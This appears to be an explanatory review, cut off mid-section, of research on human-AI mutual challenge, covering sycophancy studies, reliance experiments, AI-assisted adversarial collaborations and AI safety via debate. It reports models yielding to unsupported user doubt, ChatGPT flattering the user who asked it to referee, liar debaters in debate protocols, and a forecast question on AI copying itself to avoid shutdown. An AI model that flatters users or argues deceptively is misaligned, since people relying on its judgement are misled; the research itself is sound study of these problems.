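# Adversarial collaboration between people and AI: when mutual challenge improves decisions and when it ends in sycophancy or entrenchment

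## What mutual challenge between people and AI means, and how its effects are measured

People who use AI systems to help them make decisions can argue with those systems, and the systems can argue back. A doctor may ask a chatbot to criticize her diagnosis, for example. But a chatbot may also praise every plan an investor shows it. Psychologists, computer scientists and AI safety researchers run experiments to find out when criticism between a person and an AI system improves decisions, and when their exchanges leave people flattered or more confident in a mistake. These researchers borrow terms from several fields and don't always use them in the same way, so it helps to explain the terms using a single decision as an example.

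A loan officer is inclined to approve an application. An AI she consults might object that the repayments would take nearly half of the applicant's income, or it might agree and compliment her judgement. Alternatively, the AI might recommend refusal, and she might object that it has counted one debt twice. Or two AIs might argue in front of her, one for approval and one for refusal, and leave the decision to her.

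### Kinds of challenge

Most of the research studies language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They write answers by repeating that prediction word by word. Developers train them further on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until the second program scores its answers highly. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, which is one cause of sycophancy in AI.

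Adversarial collaboration began as a method for scientists who disagree. According to the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked them to describe each other's positions fairly, to design a test that both accept beforehand as fair and as able to change their minds, and to publish the result together, whoever wins. Agreeing on the test in advance matters most, because it stops the loser from finding fault with it afterwards. The loan officer and a sceptical colleague would be collaborating in this sense if they agreed to look up the last 200 borrowers with the same profile and to refuse the loan if more than a tenth had defaulted.

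Even the strict version of adversarial collaboration rarely changes participants' minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Few had abandoned their theory, though many had reached a more nuanced view of the problem. All 29 came from projects that had reached publication or were close to it, so the sample probably makes the method look more successful than it is.

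Writers on AI use the term more loosely, for any arrangement in which a person and an AI criticise each other's reasoning. *Adversarial Co-Thinking* (2026), a researcher's account of writing papers with AI critics, is typical. The researcher put the same question to two or three tools and sometimes asked one to criticise another's answer. There was no agreed test. The tools mostly approved of the drafts until the researcher showed them real peer reviews as a model of serious criticism.

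The two AIs arguing before the loan officer are an example of debate. AI safety researchers propose debate as a way for a weaker judge, human or machine, to supervise stronger systems, on the theory that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In many consultancy experiments, the researchers assign the answer, so the consultant argues for the right one only half the time.

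A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the objection, while an authentic dissenter holds the opposing view. This distinction is harder to draw for a language model. As a rough check, its objection is closer to authentic dissent if it recommends against a proposal when asked neutrally than if its operator instructed it to object to everything.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user where the evidence doesn't warrant it. It may lead to entrenchment, in which the user's belief becomes more extreme, more confident or harder to change without better evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Extremity and certainty are the usual measures of entrenchment, but neither is enough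 alone, because a belief can also change in these ways when the evidence improves. For example, an officer may become more certain about an application because the AI has found the applicant's payslips.

### Contradiction, challenge and warranted agreement

A challenge presents a fact or a calculation, or points out a flaw in the argument, so the other party has something to check. "Are you sure?" does none of these and is only a contradiction. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, built this difference into a test of language models. In one of their examples, a model correctly gives Brendan Canty's occupation as musician, then changes its answer to poet when the user doubts it. They call this unsupported yielding. In another, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then corrects itself after receiving a reference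 note about Max Bruch's concerto. This is rational updating, and an assistant that refused to do it would also be useless.

The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut, because a reliable person's opinion is some evidence even when it comes without reasons. Suppose the AI thinks repayment and default equally likely, and knows that the officer judges such cases correctly 70% of the time, whether the applicant goes on to repay or default. Her opinion that the applicant will repay multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.7/0.3, which raises the probability from 50% to 70%. An AI that moves to 70% has given her opinion its proper weight as evidence, while one that moves to 95% has been sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines sycophancy in roughly this way, as a larger shift towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. The paper also acknowledges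 that nobody knows the relevant probabilities in ordinary conversation, so the calculation is more useful as an ideal than as a way to measure sycophancy.

Many experiments count how often a model switches its answer after the user disagrees. *BASIL* (2025) argues that the user's message may contain valid evidence, so some switches are rational. Counting only switches from right to wrong avoids this problem, but it works only for questions with a known answer, which excludes cases such as a quarrel between flatmates.

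For such cases, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule under which sycophancy requires three conditions. The user must reveal a belief, preference or self-image; the response must shift towards it; and the shift must make the response a worse guide to the truth, for instance by dropping a caveat or accepting a doubtful premise. If the officer writes that her applicant looks solid and the AI agrees after examining the file, its agreement is warranted. The reply is sycophantic if the AI agrees but leaves out two missed payments that it would otherwise have mentioned, even if every sentence is true. Warmth doesn't count against the AI in either case.

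*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses a narrower definition that is easier to check. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model answers a neutral question correctly and then repeats the user's wrong answer, which separates sycophancy from ignorance. It also treats praise as a separate behaviour from agreement.

### What the experiments measure

Accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right, is the obvious measure, but it can miss most of what happened. Suppose the officer is reviewing ten applications, five from people who will repay and five from people who won't, and an AI argues for leniency.

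| | Before the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants approved | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Bad applicants approved | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Her average opinion of the applicants has changed a good deal, but her accuracy hasn't, because one decision went from wrong to right and another from right to wrong. Reporting only the approval rate would make the AI look powerful, while reporting only accuracy would make it look useless.

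If she was 60% sure of each decision beforehand, her confidence matched how often she was right, so she was well calibrated. If she is 80% sure afterwards, her calibration is worse, although her accuracy is the same. An AI can therefore do harm without causing any extra errors, at least until she relies on that 80% when deciding how much to risk.

Studies also need separate measures of how far people change their views and in which direction. An experiment can record how far people move from their first view in either direction, or their net movement towards the AI's recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports both for people who estimated probabilities and then saw AI recommendations. Excluding rounds that followed an apparent AI blunder, people moved their estimates by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and the net movement towards the AI's recommendation was 7.1 points.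 Almost all the movement was therefore towards the AI's recommendations, though these figures don't measure whether the recommendations were right.

To measure how AI advice affects a decision, researchers need the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The more informative measures use only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. They track how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. Final accuracy does not separate these two rates.

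In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard or a chat assistant. Final agreement with the AI was 74% in the advice-only group and between 85% and 89% in the others. Accuracy was 62% and between 63% and 67% respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With a chat assistant built on a language model, people who had started out wrong switched to correct advice 48% of the time, compared with 35% in the advice-only group. But people who had started out right resisted wrong advice only 11% of the time, compared with 57% in the advice-only group.

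Confirmation bias is one reason more information can have so little effect on accuracy. It is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. The officer who leans towards approval reads the AI's praise of the applicant closely and skims the missed payments. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two biases can combine when somebody who knows the AI's answer, and believes the AI is usually right, adopts that answer and then looks for confirmation of it.

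Experimenters also often ask how much people liked and trusted the AI. These ratings predict whether people will come back, but they are poor evidence of good decisions. Raees and Papangelis note that people can place high trust in a system merely because it sides with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, typically because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

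### Better than what?

The same result can look like a success or a failure depending on what it is compared with. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions in law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time when working alone and 71% of the time after talking with a language model, but the model alone scored 75%. They would have done better to copy its answers, and many nearly did. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. They moved less towards it when it was wrong, but not by enough to match the model's accuracy.

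Comparing people who use an AI with people who have none shows whether the AI helps, but not which of its features is responsible. Testing a feature requires a second AI that differs in one respect, and the choice of that difference affects what the study can show. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who had a challenging AI, but no more certain than people who had a neutral one. This suggests that challenge reduced certainty rather than that sycophancy increased it, a distinction the study could not have drawn without the neutral group.

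Ordinary commercial AI models are not neutral either. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites tests in which seven families of models agreed, on average, 63.7% of the time when a user simply stated a wrong opinion. An experiment that compares a deliberately sycophantic AI with an off-the-shelf model may be comparing high sycophancy with moderate sycophancy, in which case it will understate the effect.

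Control groups differ between studies. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the control group received the AI's advice but not the explanations. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes another loan experiment, which includes a group with no AI. Only the second design can measure the effect of the advice itself.

### Pairs against the better partner

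The toughest comparison for a human-AI pair is with whichever member does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected every experiment they could find that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair, which gave them 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

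The pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs beat the better partner by 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes, that gain could be chance.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also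 good at judging when to overrule the AI. The outcome depended on that judgement in over 95% of the systems they studied, because the person made the final decision.

These averages are limited evidence about challenge itself. In the typical experiment, an AI offered a recommendation, sometimes with a confidence level or an explanation, and neither addition made a significant difference. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so few involved anything like a current language model. Recchia and colleagues point out that in the studies from 2022 and 2023, the overall loss disappears but does not become a gain.

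Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier meta-analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the data. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. Pairs of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, the results point in the same direction as the earlier ones, and the two analyses share almost no data. Pairs did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those studies may differ in other ways too, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments.

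There are exceptions even in decision tasks. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of clinicians and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 realistic cases. Clinicians and models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. A mixed group loses this advantage if the AI adopts its user's opinion before answering.

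## Rival scientists who used a language model to design a joint test

Scientists settled disputes with joint experiments long before language models could help them. In 1988 the psychologists Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published four experiments they had designed together. Erez had found that people commit more strongly to a goal, and perform better, when they help to set it. Latham had found that a goal works about as well when someone else sets it. With Locke as the neutral third party, they compared procedures and noticed that Latham's experimenters gave reasons for the goals they assigned, while Erez's announced them curtly. The joint experiments showed that this difference explained much of the conflict between their findings.

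About ten years later Daniel Kahneman, who did not know of their work, devised a similar procedure and named it adversarial collaboration. He and Ralph Hertwig published the best-known early example in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The two men disagreed about how people judge Linda, a fictional woman with a history of political activism. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is a mistake because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig expected people to stop making this mistake if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description and made the meaning of "and" clear. Kahneman expected people to keep making it with one of Hertwig's proposed wordings. After running the experiments they still disagreed about what some of the results meant, and the joint article gives both interpretations.

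The three also set out rules for others. The two sides agree on a first study and publish jointly, and each names beforehand the results that would change its mind at least a little. The arbiter records these predictions and may run the study and hold the data. Either side can then ask for a follow-up experiment, because people who dislike a result quickly think of reasons why it doesn't count.

### The dispute over minority faces

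Twenty-five years later Mellers led a project in which language models did part of the preparation. The dispute began in March 2022, when Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues published *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, which reported 12 experiments with 942 participants. They argued that people overestimate how many members of minorities there are because they notice and remember whatever is rare. In one example from the experiments, described in Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*, 95% of the faces participants saw were white, but participants put the figure at about 83%. Their estimate left nearly 17% for everyone else, more than three times the true share of 5%.

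Both sides agreed that people overestimate how common rare things are, since they do it even with blue marbles among red ones. They disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the rare faces in a display also belong to a minority in the viewer's society. The evidence for this came from the fifth experiment, in which White Americans judged the proportions of Black and White faces. They overestimated the share of Black faces in a display that was 25% Black by more than they overestimated the share of White faces in a display that was 25% White.

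Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) proposed in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that the effect came from the white background behind the faces, against which darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using a white background for one version and a black one for the other, and found that the background determined which group was overestimated more. They found the same pattern in another 195 people when they replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, which don't belong to any social group. Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin responded later that month in *Reply to Gayet et al* (2022) with a preregistered replication, for which they had recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and again found the difference between Black and White faces. Each side now had its own experiments to cite, and exchanges of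 this kind often end at that point.

### What the models did and what the people did

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues brought the two camps together in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published in June 2026. Its 18 authors include three of the researchers who proposed the social explanation and all four who criticised it.

Starting from the published arguments, language models extracted the propositions that each camp was committed to and organised them so that competing ones could be compared. The team used this comparison to identify the central disagreements, and the models then drafted experiments to test them. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments.

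Both experiments independently varied the ethnicity of the minority faces in the display and the ethnic make-up of the participants' community. For example, Black and White faces might be shown on a white background to participants from a mostly White community and a mostly Black one. If brightness explains the extra overestimate, it should occur for Black faces in both communities, because they stand out equally well in both. If social experience explains it, it should occur for White faces in the mostly Black community. The fifth experiment of 2022 couldn't separate these explanations because its participants were all White Americans, for whom the darker faces were also the minority's faces.

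Participants again exaggerated the share of minorities in the displays. They exaggerated it more when the minority in the display was also a minority in their own community, as the social explanation predicts. Brightness alone cannot produce a difference that depends on where the viewer lives, though it may still play a part, and the results with grey discs still need explaining. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

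We don't know how much of this was due to the models. Mellers and colleagues state that they did not compare AI-assisted adversarial collaboration with the ordinary kind, or with any other way of resolving disputes. Gayet and colleagues had already identified the original experiment's flaw in 2022, and a good human arbiter might have used that finding to reach the same design. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign disputes to arbiters with or without a language model, then compare how long each dispute took and how far the rivals' views moved.

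Mellers and colleagues make a more modest case for the models. They suggest that an AI can state claims precisely, make it easier for rivals to work together, and serve as an impartial observer whose presence makes the process seem fairer. Seeming fair helps when people distrust each other, but a language model could still describe one camp's position more generously than the other's. The project had some protection against this because the rivals did the challenging themselves and could object to a slanted summary. The experiments then decided between them, and the models' opinion of who was right played no part in the outcome.

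The collaboration also settled only part of a larger argument. Guay, Marghetis, Wong and Landy hold that people overestimate small groups in surveys because they are unsure of the answer and shift their estimates towards the size they expect groups in general to be. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that this can't fully explain the overestimation. In two of their experiments, Black faces made up 45% of the display and participants estimated their share at more than half. Nobody expects a minority to be larger than 50%, so a shift towards prior expectations should not raise an estimate above that. Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute, but working out how much each does would take another joint test.

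### A dispute about AI risk that hardly moved

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover for at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two experts in the field. The other eleven were experts concerned about the danger. People in the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested their names.

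Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
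| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, while the sceptics' barely changed. The debate doesn't account for all of that drop. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

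The Forecasting Research Institute considered several explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding seemed unlikely, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and so did lack of effort. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The groups differed much more about the longer term: how soon AI will far surpass people in every domain, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

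The participants tried to find a test by looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, usually ones that would be answered by 2030. The Institute gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), as they must if her beliefs are consistent. At least half of each group had a question about this informative, which is still only 5 to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

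One of the best questions for both groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while a no would reassure the concerned group because AI would have progressed for years without the danger appearing. The Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

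### Why one dispute had a test and the other did not

The two camps arguing about faces made opposite predictions about an experiment that anyone could run. In the AI risk project, the disputed outcome is decades away and can't be repeated under different conditions, so the groups had to rely on earlier signs, and they mostly disagreed about which signs mattered. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. An answer that changed one group's views would often have left the other's unchanged.

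The scope of the question also mattered. The disputed part of the social explanation of the face judgements depended on a single difference between conditions. An estimate of AI risk combines many judgements, so a surprise about one of them may not change the estimate much. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that two groups so far apart should not expect to find a single question that brings them together, because if one existed, they would probably already disagree less.

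Philip Tetlock, who worked on both projects, had described the problem with Gregory Mitchell in 2009. They argued that adversarial collaboration is easiest where science needs it least, between respectful rivals who have testable theories and accept the same methods, and hardest where the camps disagree about what counts as evidence. The AI risk participants were respectful enough, but they disagreed about evidence. A language model probably wouldn't have helped them much. In the dispute over faces, the models mainly organised claims and located disagreements, which the AI risk groups had already done for themselves.

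Still, the participants put their predictions on record, and most of their questions will have answers in 2030, so it would be too harsh to call the project a failure. Those answers will show whose short-term forecasts were better, though the Institute leaves open how much that should change anyone's view of the risk by 2100.

### Do such projects settle anything?

The 29 scholars whom Isch and colleagues surveyed found adversarial collaboration harder than ordinary research but mostly worthwhile. Twenty-seven would do it again, although nine of those would want the right partner or question first. Most reported little or no personal conflict. Much of the extra effort went into definitions and methods before the data came in. That effort led one team to discover that a choice in its own analysis had helped produce the contradiction it was trying to explain.

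Their answers about changing their minds are less encouraging. About 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Five respondents thought their adversary had not moved far enough. None said the results favoured the other side, which is what we would expect to see from confirmation bias, even under rules written to restrain it. If the projects tested evenly matched theories, at least a few people should have lost, so either they did not reply to the survey or they did not notice that they had lost.

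The participants advised choosing adversaries who are willing to learn, writing agreements down, involving junior researchers with less invested in either theory, and appointing an arbiter both sides trust. The arbiters' descriptions of their job suggest that a language model could take over some of it. One arbiter avoided learning which condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results, which software can do easily. Others paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side separately, or chased busy people who had missed deadlines. Senior professors seem less likely to accept this from a chatbot.

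In January 2026, Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies the reliability of published research, complained in Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* that adversarial collaborations are rare, do not overcome human bias, and tend to end in a call for more research. He wants scientists to declare winners so that their field can move on.

The record partly supports him. Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted complete defeat. They reply that many theories in the social sciences hold under some conditions and fail under others, so it is often wrong to expect a single winner. Latham and Erez, for example, had each been right about a particular way of assigning goals. But the loser of any dispute can also say that the truth is complicated. To make that harder, Isch and colleagues recommend recording beforehand what each side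 believes and what each possible result would imply. They also suggest recruiting researchers who are sympathetic to a theory but did not invent it, because the inventors of weak theories may refuse to take part.

Another reply is that the test is valuable because it is severe. The philosopher Mayo quotes a 2025 article by Ceci and colleagues, who argue that rivals have a strong motive to look for flaws in each other's predictions, and that a claim that survives this scrutiny deserves more confidence. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) argues that one alternative, open science practices, cannot fully deal with contradictory findings. A researcher can share every file and still design the experiment to suit his theory.

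A large collaboration on consciousness, which tested two theories against each other, gives some support to both Schimmack and his opponents. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely among its regions, and integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system forms a unified whole. Supporters of both agreed on the predictions in advance. According to Radboud University's *What is consciousness?*, the results showed that both theories were partly incorrect. The results did not settle the dispute, but they offered more than a call for further research, since each theory failed on something its own supporters had predicted. The work was also slow, taking seven years from its beginnings in Seattle to its publication in April 2025, according to the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal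 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

Schimmack proposes a much faster remedy, which is to use AI as a referee because, he argues, it has no stake in who wins. He tried this on his own dispute with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet, who had criticised z-curve, a statistical method that Schimmack helped develop. Z-curve estimates how many unfavourable results researchers have left unpublished. Schimmack asked ChatGPT to judge their exchange. It wrote a football report in which Schimmack won 5–4 and was man of the match, and it advised him not to reply again.

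ChatGPT credited van Zwet with some valid points and faulted Schimmack for a defensive tone. But it addressed Schimmack as "you" throughout its final assessment, so it had plainly identified which side was asking. Like a coach, it told him that he had "won on substance" and invited him to bring any new simulations by van Zwet to it first. He may well have had the better argument, and a single case cannot establish sycophancy. A simple check would be to give ChatGPT the same exchange with the names removed, and then again as if van Zwet were asking. If the winner changed with the person asking, the score would be worthless. The two camps in the dispute over faces faced less of this risk because they used the models to prepare a test and let the participants' answers decide it.

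## AI debaters before judges who already hold a view

The dispute over faces ended in an experiment, but someone judging a debate between two AIs has only the debaters' statements and her own beliefs to go on. It therefore matters whether a debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong.

### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

Developers often train AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, but this stops working when a question is too hard for the raters. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for such questions. Two AIs each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

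"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check this claim without comparing every destination. If a better answer than Alice's existed, Bob could have won by giving it, so Alice does best by starting with the best answer she knows.

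The argument depends on four premises:

- The judge can check the point on which the debaters finally disagree, even if she could not check the whole argument.
- When one debater says something false, the other can find the flaw. This is why Irving and colleagues want debaters of roughly equal strength.
- Keeping a lie going is harder than refuting it, because the liar has to answer each challenge with a new claim that fits the known facts.
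- The judge accepts a sound refutation even if she believed the lie beforehand.

Irving and colleagues treat the premise about lying as the central one and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

In a debate about mathematics, the judge may have to check very little. Suppose Alice gives a wrong figure for how many prime numbers there are below a million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge can check that these add up to her total, and if they do, at least one of them must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues show that a judge capable only of quick calculations could referee perfect debaters on any problem in the class PSPACE, which is roughly the set of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount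 of memory, however long it takes.

A small experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. When shown six random pixels, the program identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer. Neither debater could fake a pixel, and later experiments suggest that this matters a lot.

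Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a refutation may depend on a fact that both AIs know but the judge rejects. The researchers suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge well.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The main objection is that a debater may not be able to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. An argument may be so long or complicated that both debaters know it contains a mistake but neither can say where.

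Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both AIs know from a quick test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he has to guess which. If he guesses wrong, the judge checks a true claim and sides with Alice. In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test, but on harder questions he may have good grounds for thinking an argument is wrong and no such simple way to show it.

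The original mathematics avoided this difficulty by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount. However, both debaters must then write out the entire argument for any claim they make, in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

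*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she has the direction right. They then break that subclaim down the same way, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

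In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks is probably empty. Bob's estimate is then off by only ten percentage points, and by about one after the next split, so Alice earns very little. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice can gain only by showing that his doubts are misplaced.

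An honest Alice can win provided that she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't overturn the whole. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Take the claim that most of 12 studies favour a drug, when eight of them do. If a critic discredits two of those eight at random, each has a one in four chance of being discredited, but the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that fails if any one step fails has a ρ of 100.

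ρ also affects how long training takes. With five rounds and a ρ of 4, developers would need about 4⁵, or roughly 1,000, debates before they saw a useful signal. If Bob picked one of ten subclaims at random in every round, catching a single lie would take around 10⁵, or 100,000, debates.

These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the rules cannot distinguish fragile arguments for true claims from those for false ones. Their own proof was also hard to check. The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong, and three of the six researchers on the July 2026 revision found and corrected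 the mistake.

The mathematics also assumes that the human judge answers the simplest questions correctly. It doesn't help when the judge's beliefs are systematically wrong, a problem Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

### Why a hidden text made debate look good

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments, which had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate led to more accurate answers than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from judges, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Judges were more accurate when the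 debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive, because they believed the consultant more often whether or not it was right.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably improve on asking the judge directly.

A hidden text helps because the honest debater can quote it. In some of these experiments, a mark showed the judge that a quotation was genuine, so she learned facts that she lacked and could trust, as with the pixels in the digit experiment. Without such a text, she may hear two plausible stories and be unable to check either. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that a hidden text is a good stand-in for the problem of judging advanced AI, which will probably reason better than its judges as well as having read more.

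### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and chose judges who already held a view. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

Participants first chose between two general claims about a technology, and the researchers kept the numbers who picked the true and false claims roughly equal. Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Participants were told not to look anything up.

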